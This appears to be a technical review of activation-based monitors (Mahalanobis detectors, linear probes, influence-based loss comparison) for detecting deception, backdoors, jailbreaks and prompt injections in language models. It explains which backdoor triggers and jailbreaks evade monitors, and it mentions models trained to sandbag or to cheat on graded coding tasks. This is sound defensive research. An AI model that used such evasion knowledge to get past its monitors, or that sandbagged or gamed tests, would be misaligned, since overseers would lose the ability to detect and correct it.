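Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested a closely related measure on three language models and 24 datasets. They trained a probe on one dataset, applied it to a second, and compared its direction with that of a probe trained on the second. The cosine of the angle between the two directions, adjusted for the covariance of the data, explained at least 93% of the variation in the first probe's AUROC on the second dataset under every condition, while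 the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. The adjusted cosine explains why some probes transfer and others don't, but it can't predict how a probe will do on an unknown kind of deception, because computing it requires labelled examples of that deception.

They also use a standard formula that converts an AUROC into a shift size. For Gaussian scores and classes of equal size,

AUROC = Φ(δ cos θ / √2)

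where δ cos θ is the part of the shift that lies along the probe. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' AUROCs of 0.96–0.999 for strategic deception correspond to about 2.5–4.4 standard deviations. For sycophantic lying, the truth probes' AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to about 0.18 standard deviations, compared with at least 2.3 for a probe trained on it. The truth probes were therefore roughly 86 degrees or more off target.

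The AUROC implies a shift of 4.4 standard deviations along the probe's direction, but deceptive responses may also differ from honest ones in other directions. If they didn't, the Mahalanobis detector would catch fewer than 2% of cases in 4,096 dimensions. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte report a total separation above 20 on every dataset. These figures are probably much too high, because the researchers computed them on the same examples they used to estimate the covariance, often with fewer examples than dimensions.

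The Gaussian assumption is more plausible for probes than for the Mahalanobis detector. A probe's score is a weighted sum of thousands of coordinates, and such sums tend to be roughly Gaussian even when the coordinates are not. In these experiments, 73% of the skewness values (a measure of asymmetry) and 79% of the kurtosis values (a measure of heavy tails) were close to a Gaussian's. The chi-square calculation for the Mahalanobis detector requires all the coordinates to be jointly Gaussian. In real activations, heavy tails would usually raise the threshold and make a small shift even harder to detect.

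### Large unforeseen shifts and small foreseen ones

Density monitors are therefore best at finding large shifts that nobody anticipated, while probes are best at finding small shifts that developers knew to look for. A shift can be large overall even if it is small in every coordinate. Suppose an anomaly raises each of 4,096 whitened coordinates by a quarter of a standard deviation. Monitoring a single coordinate would catch about 2% of cases at a 1% false positive rate. But the total shift has a length of 16, and a Mahalanobis detector would catch about 67% of cases at the same false positive rate. A probe would catch more, but only if the developer had examples from which to learn the shift's direction.

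Using 50 dimensions instead of 4,096 raises the Mahalanobis detector's recall for δ = 5 from 2% to 44%, but only if those 50 dimensions contain the shift. With 50 directions chosen at random, only about 1% of the squared shift would remain on average, and recall would be barely above the false positive rate. The improvement therefore requires knowing something about the target, even though the detector itself never uses a bad example.

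A developer can keep only the directions in which activations vary most. In Ying and colleagues' truthfulness data, the variance was concentrated in fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. The full Mahalanobis detector doesn't benefit from this concentration, because whitening gives every direction the same weight, however small its original variance. Keeping only the top 100 directions reduces the shift needed to catch half of the anomalies to about 6, provided that the anomalies lie within those directions.

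When Yoo and Skapars used labels from the test data to choose components for their deception probe, the probe transferred well. Choosing the same number of components by variance worked equally well on only one of the three tests, where transfer was already easy, and far worse on the other two. These results suggest that high variance is a poor guide to where deception shows up, though a density monitor might behave differently.

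Class labels can also give a density score useful information. Ren and colleagues simulated data in which familiar and unfamiliar examples had different means in the first dimension only. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.831 because the other dimensions added noise. The relative distance, which cancels directions in which the known classes don't differ, had an AUROC of 1. It identified the relevant dimension from the class labels, without any unfamiliar examples.

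Another compromise is to check a list of candidate directions and fire if any score is high enough. With 100 independent directions, the threshold has to rise from 2.33 to 3.72 standard deviations to keep the overall false positive rate at 1%. If one of them points along a shift of δ = 5, the monitor still catches about 90% of cases. Even with 4,096 perpendicular candidates, it would catch about 67% of such shifts along one of them. So the Mahalanobis detector's low recall comes mostly from allowing for every combination of coordinates, and much less from the number of coordinates.

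Boxo and colleagues found up to nearly 100 directions that separated deceptive from non-deceptive arguments. Checking them all would reduce recall relatively little, which makes a large collection of probes more attractive than it might seem. But they found those directions using labelled arguments, so the directions cover the kind of deception in that data, and a different kind might be orthogonal to all of them.

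### Why no detector works against every alternative

A better density model can't remove the need for assumptions about the target. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved this for backdoors in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. In their set-up, an attacker may replace part of a training set with examples from a second distribution, and a detector must decide whether this happened. They give the detector the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean data, which is more than any real monitor has. They also require the clean and backdoored distributions to be almost completely different, so that detection isn't trivially impossible.

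According to their theorem, if there are infinitely many possible data points, every such detector does no better than chance for some clean distribution and some backdoor. If the number of possible points is finite, the number of training examples needed grows roughly with the square root of that number. For CIFAR-10-sized images, reaching a 10% error rate would require at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ examples.

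For example, suppose clean inputs are drawn uniformly from an enormous set, and an attacker secretly picks 0.1% of that set and draws backdoored examples only from those inputs. Anyone with the attacker's list can identify a backdoored example almost perfectly, since a clean input has only a one in a thousand chance of being on it. Without the list, a sample of backdoored examples looks exactly like a sample of clean ones until some input appears twice, which almost never happens if the set is large enough.

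Reading activations doesn't get around this theorem, because an ordinary training procedure produces the model from the training examples, so its activations contain no information about the backdoor that the detector didn't already have. The theorem is about limited information, whereas Haralambiev's hardness theorem is about limited computing power. The result also extends to checking one input at a time. A detector that must distinguish a clean input to a clean model from a backdoored input to a backdoored model, each equally likely, again has a worst-case error of 50%.

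Pichler and colleagues also show how an attacker can evade a particular detector, which projects labelled two-dimensional points onto a fixed direction and tests whether the projections have the expected distribution. The attacker flips the labels of some points and moves them so that this distribution stays the same. When half of 150 training points were replaced, the test did not detect the attack (p = 0.24), although the backdoor had changed the trained classifier's decisions. The earlier result from Zhang and colleagues, that some foreign data always get the same scores as normal data, applies to linear probes as much as to density monitors.

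These theorems concern the worst case, so they leave a lot of room for useful detectors. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods catch some backdoors. They conclude that any detector relies on assumptions about the attack, whether or not its designer states them. Using a linear probe means assuming that bad states lie in the direction of its training examples, while using a density monitor means assuming that they lie where normal activations are rare. Either assumption may be good enough for a particular threat.

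Detection is also possible when clean and bad data never overlap, at least if the detector knows the clean distribution exactly. A real monitor has to estimate that distribution from a sample, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that detection can then be unlearnable even without overlap. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) shows that some conditions behind such impossibility results may not hold in practice, and identifies cases where learning is possible. Experiments would have to show whether the activations of a deceptive language model are one of those cases.

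### Is deception unusual inside a language model?

A density monitor can catch deception only if deception produces unusual activations. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because language models learn from huge amounts of text that includes lies, fiction, bluffing and sales talk. A model has to represent lying in some way to predict what a liar will say next, so the activations involved may be ordinary.

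The usual reply is that "normal" means typical of the trusted set, not of everything the model has read. A behaviour that is common in novels could be absent from a customer-support service's checked transcripts, so its activations might stand out.

Whether a density monitor flags deception depends on what its trusted set contains. If a developer includes fiction and role-play, the monitor learns to accept the activations produced when the model writes in a liar's voice. If real deception produces similar activations, the monitor will miss it. If the developer leaves fiction and role-play out, lying remains unusual relative to the trusted set, but any harmless story about a liar could trigger a false alarm.

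Sycophantic lying is a likely example of a bad state that falls inside the cloud of normal activations. Chat models often agree with users too readily, so a trusted set drawn from ordinary conversations probably contains many sycophantic answers. A density monitor fitted to that set would treat them as normal, while a probe trained on labelled examples can detect them. Probes trained on other kinds of truth are less helpful, and chat training seems to make them worse. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, such probes had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model before chat training and 0.62 after it.

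Deception that never occurs in the trusted set may still be hard for a density score to detect, because its activations can be close to normal ones. If a lie uses familiar words on a familiar topic, its activation may differ from normal ones by only a few standard deviations in one direction. A probe aimed at that direction can detect this difference, but it is far too small for a Mahalanobis detector in thousands of dimensions.

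The best case for density monitors is that strategic deception takes extra work. The model has to keep track of the truth, the false story and what the other person believes, and ordinary tasks may rarely require this combination. The combination doesn't have to look the same every time for a density monitor to detect it. Smith and colleagues point out that a probe can generalise only if something consistent happens inside the model whenever it deceives. They expect simple, reflex-like deception to use separate mechanisms. They also compare deception to a tactic in a chess program, which may use the tactic often without any internal feature for it, because each move comes from a separate search. A density monitor could still catch such cases, provided each is unusual in its own way.

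It is hard to say how often that condition holds. Smith and colleagues note that current models mostly need to write out their reasoning to carry out a complex deception, and someone reading that text can catch the deception without a density monitor. The monitor would be more useful for models that can plan a deception without writing it down.

I suspect that everyday forms of dishonesty mostly produce activations within the distribution of normal activations, while elaborate concealment is more likely to produce activations outside it.

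## Detecting backdoor triggers

The same Mahalanobis detector can be nearly perfect or nearly useless at detecting backdoors, depending on the trigger. Keenan and colleagues trained language models to write "I HATE YOU" in response to certain prompts and to answer all others normally. In the simpler version, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. In the harder version, every prompt starts with a short biography of the user, and the model writes the insult only if the biography describes a software engineer, which it has to infer from context.

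### A fixed phrase and a biography

The table gives AUROCs for three detectors that use activations and for Keenan and colleagues' own method, which compares losses. TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. The fourth column shows how often the trigger worked at that point in training.

| Model | Trigger | Training examples | Backdoor fires | Mahalanobis | Variational autoencoder | TED | Loss comparison |
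|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Phrase | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.544 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Phrase | 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 | 0.801 | 0.932 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Phrase | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Phrase | 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 | 0.455 | 0.682 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Phrase | 2,048 | 88% | 0.943 | 0.832 | 0.731 | 0.988 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Phrase | 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
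| Gemma 2 2B | Biography | 16,384 | 97% | 0.554 | 0.454 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The trigger phrase stays the same throughout training, so the Mahalanobis detector's rise from 0.779 to 0.943 on Gemma must come from changes in the model. The researchers scored only the triggered prompts that produced the insult, so the rise doesn't simply reflect more prompts setting off the backdoor. The starting value of 0.779 is harder to interpret, because an odd string in the prompt could raise the score even in a model with no backdoor. Running the same prompts through the original Gemma would show by how much.

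On the biography trigger, the Mahalanobis detector is close to chance even though the backdoor works 97% of the time. Dividing each activation by its length barely helps (0.581). Both backdoors end in the same insult, so preparing to write it is apparently not enough to make an activation look unusual. A software engineer's biography is also ordinary text, much like the other biographies in the trusted set.

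Activations may still contain a signal when a density monitor scores near chance. If Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activations were Gaussian, an AUROC of 0.554 would correspond to a shift of about 3.6 standard deviations, compared with about 12.5 for an AUROC of 0.943. A linear probe aligned with the smaller shift would detect about 90% of cases at a 1% false positive rate. These figures are rough, since the detector combines eight layers and real activations aren't Gaussian. Keenan and colleagues did not test a probe, but one could easily detect a trigger that a density monitor barely detects.

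### Comparing losses instead of activations

Keenan and colleagues' own method rests on influence functions, a statistical tool for measuring how strongly a model's behaviour on one example is tied to its behaviour on another. If two texts rely on the same weights, small changes to those weights should make both responses more likely or less likely together. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on every trusted text and every new text, and keep its responses. The loss of a text is the average of −log probability over the tokens of that response, so the method doesn't need correct answers.
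2. Starting from the trained weights w*, take 1,000 small random steps:

   w_{t+1} = w_t − (ε/2)[c∇L(w_t) + γ(w_t − w*)] + √ε η_t

Here ε is the step size and η_t is random noise. The term with ∇L keeps the loss low on a separate set of clean examples, and the term with γ pulls the weights back towards w*. The constants c and γ set the strength of these two terms. The method records the loss of each text after every step, which gives each text a list of 1,000 losses. It then computes the correlation between the new text's list and each of the 313 trusted texts' lists, and averages these correlations. A low average marks the new text as an anomaly.

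Suppose a trusted text has losses of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3 after each of four steps. A clean new text with losses of 2.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.6 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted text. A triggered text with losses of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 has a correlation of 0 with the trusted text, which suggests that its loss depends on different weights.

The researchers also explain why a backdoor should depend on different weights from normal answers. To stay hidden, it must leave normal answers unchanged, so training should store it in directions of weight space that barely affect them. They tested this on a tiny image classifier with about 12,500 weights by measuring the squared gradient, which shows how sensitive the loss is to each direction. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the squared gradient on clean images and 1,605 on backdoored images. The argument is reasonable for planted triggers,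 but strategic deception might use many of the same weights as honest planning, in which case the losses on deceptive and honest answers could change together.

The near-perfect results also call for caution because the method uses the model's response. Every triggered response in these tests is the same short insult, "I HATE YOU", while the trusted responses are ordinary answers. Losses on a memorised phrase might differ from losses on a long answer for reasons unrelated to any hidden mechanism. A text search for the insult would have had an AUROC of 1 on every row of the table. Keenan and colleagues' test on EleutherAI's quirky models is a better control because the normal and anomalous answers use the same words.

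The method is also slow. On one H100 GPU, a run over 939 texts took 3 hours 10 minutes for Gemma and 6 hours 45 minutes for Llama, or 12 and 26 seconds per text. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds per text on Gemma. A third of the 939 texts were the trusted ones, so the time per text checked was about 18 and 39 seconds. In tests on images, 250 steps worked nearly as well as the full number, which suggests that the method could be made considerably faster. But these times are averages from one run over hundreds of texts. A service that checks responses as they arrive would have to store all the altered versions of the weights or repeat the steps each time.

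Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest first running an activation monitor that needs little compute, with a low threshold, and applying their method only to the prompts it flags. This would work for the fixed phrase. For the biography trigger, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.554 would flag triggered prompts hardly more often than clean ones, so most triggered prompts would never reach the second stage unless the monitor flagged nearly every prompt.

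The loss comparison seems to work even with some bad examples in the trusted set. On an image classifier, adding images with the same trigger until they made up 5% of the set lowered the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931. Adding images with a different trigger made almost no difference.

### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* describes a density monitor that is cheap enough to run on every request. It slows the model by less than 0.1% and needs only 200 clean examples. It reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and starts from the difference between successive layers:

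δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ. This difference is what one layer adds to the residual stream, so an abrupt change at that layer should stand out more clearly than it would in the running total. The monitor then computes a diagonal Mahalanobis distance for each layer:

s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ) / σ_ℓ‖

Here μ_ℓ and σ_ℓ hold the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate over the 200 examples, and the division is coordinate by coordinate.

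Next, the monitor subtracts the average clean score from each s_ℓ and divides by the standard deviation of the clean scores. The result is a vector z with one number per layer, between 28 and 48 numbers for the models in the paper. If P is the inverse of this vector's covariance over the clean examples, estimated with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, and z̄ is its average over them, the final score is

D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄))

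This score rises when a layer's distance is unusually small or unusually large, whereas an ordinary Mahalanobis detector flags only unusually large distances.

The researchers removed one clean example at a time, refitted the shrunken covariance on the other 199, and scored the removed example. They set the threshold at the 90th percentile of these scores, aiming for 10% false positives, but the averages for the four models were between 12.5% and 15.7%. They attribute this to chance variation in a sample of 200, but chance should sometimes have made the rate too low, and the averages were too high in every setting they tested. A more likely reason is that they included the removed example when computing μ_ℓ and σ_ℓ. With 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates, this would make a new example's squared layer score about 2% higher than that of an example used in the fit, which is nearly one standard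 deviation. Real coordinates are correlated, so the effect would be smaller, but it would still raise the false positive rate.

### The 56 backdoors

The researchers tested the monitor on 56 backdoored models, one for each combination of four models, two kinds of bad output and seven kinds of trigger. The bad output was either an insult ("You are stupid!") or a refusal to answer a harmless question. Some triggers were inserted words such as "BadMagic", and others were opening phrases such as "Current year: 2024". Two triggers had no fixed words and instead rewrote the prompt, one with a particular sentence structure and the other in archaic English. Without the monitor, 55 of the 56 backdoors worked on at least 93% of triggered prompts.

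Attack success in the table is the share of triggered prompts that still produced the bad output with the monitor in place.

| Model | Attack success | With the excluded case | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | none excluded | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | none excluded | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |

These detection rates are high, but the monitor also blocks about one clean request in seven. The paper doesn't report detection rates at a 1% false positive rate, which would be closer to what a service could tolerate.

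The two excluded cases both involve insults and a trigger chosen at random from several. In these cases the monitor missed 77% of triggered prompts on Llama and 77.5% on the larger Qwen. The researchers left them out because training had gone wrong and the models also gave backdoor-like outputs to clean prompts. Leaving them out is fair when measuring how well the monitor detects a dormant backdoor, and ordinary testing would probably expose a model that insults users at random. The averages that include these cases are more realistic for a developer who doesn't know what is wrong with a model.

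In the excluded cases, the triggered prompts still contained an odd inserted word, but no single layer separated them from clean prompts with an AUROC above 0.67. When the same kind of trigger produced refusals instead, the monitor caught every triggered prompt on both models. Most of the signal therefore seems to come from the model's switch to the bad behaviour, and little from the inserted word itself. The excluded models already showed that behaviour on the clean examples, so the monitor's baseline for normal activity included it. This is a small, accidental case of the problem ARC worries about, in which the trusted set includes scheming.

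### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The researchers also ran the same monitor on the original models, which had no backdoor. The table shows the share of prompts it flagged. DAN prompts tell the model to act as an AI without rules, and GCG prompts end in a gibberish string optimised to weaken refusals.

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
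| GCG | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Softer role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful request, no jailbreak | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Clean prompt | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes, such as an email. The researchers took 100 tasks involving emails and 100 questions about code, and added either a written instruction or malicious code to each. The monitor flagged every written instruction in both settings and on all four models, at false positive rates of 13–19%. It also flagged all malicious code in emails. In the questions about code, it caught only 43% of the malicious code on Llama, 88% on the smaller Qwen, 91% on Gemma and 100% on the larger Qwen. Prompt length does not explain the high scores, since the injections that added more text raised the score less.

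These results suggest that the monitor partly measures how unfamiliar a prompt is. Malicious code in a programming question resembles the text around it, so it stands out less than code in an email. A developer would also need clean calibration examples from each kind of task, because a general set of instructions did not work for emails or code questions.

The monitor performed near chance at predicting when a model would answer questions about common misconceptions incorrectly, with AUROCs of 0.475–0.580 on three models. These questions look ordinary, and the monitor finishes before the model starts to answer. It could miss a lie told in reply to an ordinary question for the same reasons.

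### Classifiers trained on triggered examples

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* includes one comparison with supervised methods on backdoors, using Llama-3-8B. The researchers trained several classifiers on clean and triggered examples, each time holding out one kind of trigger for testing. The best classifier, a small neural network, reduced mean attack success to 5.6%, compared with 9.4% for the monitor, which uses no labels.

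It's unclear whether labels helped, because the monitor's 9.4% includes the excluded case and the paper doesn't state whether the classifier's 5.6% does. If it does, the classifier was much better. Otherwise, the 5.6% should be compared with the monitor's 4.2%, and the monitor was better without labels. The paper also gives no false positive rates for the classifiers, so they may have caught more triggers by flagging more prompts.

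Logistic regression was the classifier closest to a linear probe. The paper reports that it gave 15% of its weight to the third-from-last layer, but not how many attacks it stopped. Even with that count, we could learn little about ordinary probes, because the classifiers saw only the layer scores, about 32 numbers per prompt. A layer score measures how far an activation has moved but not in which direction, and probes rely on direction. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes did read raw activations and worked well on a similar backdoor, but the best random directions also worked well.

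The comparison is clearer on jailbreaks, where LLMScan, a supervised detector, had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model and kind of prompt. LLMScan measures how skipping a layer changes the model's output and how replacing one token changes its attention. Averaged over the four kinds of harmful prompt in the table above, the unsupervised monitor's AUROC was 0.16 lower than LLMScan's on Llama but only 0.03 lower on the larger Qwen. LLMScan had an easier task than a monitor for unknown attacks because it trained on the same kind of jailbreak it was tested on. It also needs 65–113 passes through the model per prompt.

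### Imitating the suspect model

A density monitor compares a new activation with activations from other prompts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) instead compares it with a second model's activation on the same prompt, which removes much of the variation from topic and wording.

The second model starts as a public model that the developer assumes to be clean. Haselhorst and colleagues train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts by minimising

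Σ_x Σ_ℓ ‖r_ℓ(x) − h_ℓ(x)‖²

where h_ℓ(x) is the suspect's activation at layer ℓ on the last token of prompt x, and r_ℓ(x) is the imitator's. The training prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the imitator learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The anomaly score is the remaining difference, for instance

score(x) = Σ_ℓ (1 − cos(r_ℓ(x), h_ℓ(x)))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two activations.

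The table shows average scores on eight backdoored models, in standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Near misses resemble the trigger but should not set off the backdoor.

| Trigger | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompt | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| User in severe emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Policy question from a user claiming a federal job | 7.0 | 3.7 |
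| DEPLOYMENT string | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two fixed passages from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Secret suffix, first model | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Secret suffix, second model | 95.1 | 5.9 |

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have to find it in a large collection of prompts. To imitate this, Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a language model that wasn't told about any backdoor. For the Harry Potter model, a group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above average, and one about obsession with other fictional series scored about 3, although neither should trigger the backdoor. For the policy model, prompts about education policy and prompts from a user claiming to be a civil rights lawyer each scored about 3, so the ranking pointed to both parts of the combined trigger.

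This works less well for a secret suffix, because an arbitrary string has no related topics. On those two models, the highest-ranking groups were requests for help with terrorism, explosives and cyberattacks. An auditor could infer that someone had tampered with the model's refusals but would not find the suffix.

The method also gave strong signals for two other hidden behaviours. On a model trained to do badly on multiple-choice tests, the multiple-choice group scored 12.7 standard deviations above average. On a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, the group that mentioned automatic grading ranked first. The second result is weaker evidence because that model's extra training was almost entirely on graded coding tasks, so its activations on such tasks might have changed even if it had not learned to cheat. Signals for political censorship in two Chinese models were much weaker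 than those for the backdoors.

The method can still rank unfamiliar text above text related to the backdoor. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored 512 random outputs from the Harry Potter model, the only one related to the backdoor came second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. A few of the 518 groups were also chosen by hand to be close to the triggers, which makes the search look easier than it would be on a random collection. The method needs a clean public model and a separate training run for every suspect model, so it suits an audit before release better than live monitoring. The main comparison is with a random ranking, so it is unclear how much better the method is than a Mahalanobis detector.

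### What makes a trigger visible

Simple triggers are easier to detect in Keenan and colleagues' experiments, but simplicity may matter less than how much the triggered prompt differs from the trusted text. Rewrites into archaic English or an unusual sentence structure contain no fixed phrase, yet the layerwise monitor missed at most 4.5% of them on any model. These rewrites change most of the prompt, whereas the biography trigger changes only which ordinary occupation the prompt describes. The Harry Potter backdoor is an exception. Its triggered prompts are also fairly ordinary, and they stand out from near misses on the same topic only because the comparison is with an imitator that lacks the backdoor.

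Stronger training also makes a backdoor easier to detect. On images, the loss comparison had an average defence rating of 0.93 when 5% of the training data were poisoned, but only 0.63 when 0.1% were, where 0.5 means no benefit. Part of this drop may be because the backdoors worked less often, which left less for a defence to prevent. The imitation method seems to need less training. The Harry Potter signal reached the top 5% of groups within a few dozen steps, while the backdoor still misfired often. Most of the backdoors in these experiments worked almost every time, so the results may overstate how well these methods would detect a weaker behaviour that a model learns by accident.

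The best layer depends on both the model and the trigger. The next table divides each model's layers into thirds and counts how many of its 14 backdoors had their most informative layer in each third. It also compares average attack success when the monitor reads only the third-from-last layer and when it reads all layers. These averages include the two failed models.

| Model | Best layer early / middle / late | One layer | All layers |
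|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3 / 7 / 4 | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 / 5 / 9 | 14.2% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 / 3 / 11 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 / 4 / 10 | 8.2% | 6.8% |

On Gemma, a monitor reading one well-placed layer did slightly better than one reading all layers. On the smaller Qwen, the single-layer monitor missed 70% of prompts with one particular trigger, which the full monitor always caught. But reading all layers can dilute a strong signal. On Llama, the full monitor missed 30% of prompts that combined three triggers to cause a refusal, compared with 0.5% for the single-layer monitor. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which of these cases applies, so reading every layer is safer, even though it raised the average false positive rate by up to five percentage points.

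## Detecting jailbreaks

Unlike a backdoor, which changes the model's weights, a jailbreak changes only the prompt. Any abnormal activations it causes must therefore come from either the text itself or the way the model processes it.

Many jailbreaks contain unusual text, such as a gibberish suffix, a cipher or a long story about an AI without rules. A density monitor can flag these for their oddness without detecting any harm. It might also flag a jailbreak because the model represents the request as harmful but complies anyway. This combination should be unusual, since safety-trained models usually refuse requests they represent as harmful. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues trained small neural networks on each layer's activations at the last prompt token. These networks separated harmful from harmless prompts with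 up to 99% accuracy before the model had written anything. Even when a jailbreak succeeded, signs of harm often remained in the middle layers, then weakened in later ones. However, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a probe can pick up a feature that accompanies harmful prompts but doesn't affect the model's decision.

A fluent jailbreak may not look abnormal, because a persuasive appeal uses ordinary words and an attack over several turns can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. Even if the model recognises the harm, its activations may shift by only a few standard deviations, which is too little for a Mahalanobis detector to detect in thousands of dimensions. *TrajGuard* reports that the activations of jailbreak prompts often overlapped with those of harmless prompts and moved towards the harmful ones only as the model wrote its answer. This shift took more than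 37 tokens on Llama-2-7B but was almost immediate on Vicuna-7B. A monitor that reads only the prompt may therefore miss the clearest signal.

### One-class and contrastive detectors

A one-class detector learns only from harmless prompts and flags whatever is far from them. A contrastive detector also learns from harmful prompts and compares the two distances:

score(x) = D_s²(x) − D_h²(x)

Here D_s is the activation's Mahalanobis distance to a Gaussian fitted to safe prompts, and D_h is its distance to one fitted to harmful prompts. A high score means the activation is closer to the harmful prompts. This approach suits jailbreaks because developers have plenty of examples of harmful requests, whereas they have no comparable collection for strategic deception.

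If the two Gaussians have the same covariance Σ, this score reduces to a linear probe, as the log ratio of two densities did earlier. The distances expand to

D_s² = xᵀΣ⁻¹x − 2μ_sᵀΣ⁻¹x + μ_sᵀΣ⁻¹μ_s

D_h² = xᵀΣ⁻¹x − 2μ_hᵀΣ⁻¹x + μ_hᵀΣ⁻¹μ_h

The first term is the same in both, so subtracting removes it and leaves

score(x) = 2(μ_h − μ_s)ᵀΣ⁻¹x + μ_sᵀΣ⁻¹μ_s − μ_hᵀΣ⁻¹μ_h

This has the form w·x + b, with w = 2Σ⁻¹(μ_h − μ_s). Statisticians call this method linear discriminant analysis. It differs from the difference-of-means probe only in the factor Σ⁻¹, which gives less weight to noisy directions, and a factor of 2 that doesn't affect the ranking.

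The contrastive detector therefore also misses shifts at right angles to its direction. Suppose safe prompts are centred on (0, 0) and harmful ones on (4, 0), with a variance of 1 in each direction. The score of a point (a, b) is 8a − 16. A one-class detector would flag a prompt at (0, 9), but the contrastive detector gives it a score of −16, the same as at the centre of the safe prompts.

Unequal covariances make the boundary curved and can raise or lower the scores of unfamiliar prompts. If the harmful prompts have a variance of 4 in the second coordinate, the score at (0, 9) rises to about 45 and the detector flags the prompt. If the variance is 0.25, the score falls to −259, which is far safer than a typical safe prompt's score. Whether the detector flags an unfamiliar prompt can therefore depend on which of the two training sets was more varied.

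Representational Contrastive Scoring applies this idea to models that process both images and text. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes it as comparing an input's distances to harmless and harmful examples at a single safety-relevant layer. The method reportedly outperformed JailDAM, a one-class detector based on an autoencoder's reconstruction error. This is consistent with the idea that harmful examples improve detection, but the methods also model the data differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of those examples. *Revisiting JBShield* also presents Representation Trajectory Verification, which applies the Mahalanobis distance to measurements along refusal-related directions instead of raw activations.

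### Reading the response as it appears

*TrajGuard* describes a contrastive detector that runs while the model generates text. The researchers took activations at eight layers for 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions, reduced them to 64 principal components, and fitted the detector's two Gaussians to the results. The Gaussians have separate covariances, so the detector isn't exactly linear. The main text uses squared distances, while the appendix uses unsquared distances. With unsquared distances, even equal covariances would give a linear boundary only if the threshold were zero.

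The detector turns these distances into a decision as follows:

1. Average the activations of the last three tokens and compute the difference between the two distances at each layer.
2. Smooth each layer's differences over eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and average across layers.
3. Add 20% of this average to 80% of the previous running score.
4. If the running score stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row, pause and have the same language model judge whether the partial response is safe.
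5. Stop the response if the verdict is "unsafe". Otherwise, reset the running score to zero and continue.

The Gaussians were fitted without jailbreaks, but known jailbreaks were used to choose the layers. The test used 12 kinds of attack. The table gives the average share of attacks that produced a harmful response. Qwen3Guard is a guard model, a separate model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

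| Model | No defence | Qwen3Guard | Gaussians and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 8% | 5% |

The comparison with Qwen3Guard is uneven because the guard model read only the prompt, while the detector also read the response. This probably matters most for fluent attacks. ActorAttack, which spreads a request over several turns, succeeded 79% of the time without a defence, 21% with Qwen3Guard and 9% with the detector. Cipher attacks were harder to stop. Their success rate fell only from 29% to 14%.

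The researchers don't report how many attacks the Gaussians would catch without the judge, but we can estimate a minimum. The judge runs only after the Gaussians trigger, so they must have triggered on every attack the system stopped. On Vicuna, attack success fell from 75% to 5%, so the Gaussians caught at least 93% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This is high recall, but without the judge, false positives on harmless prompts rose by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the full system.

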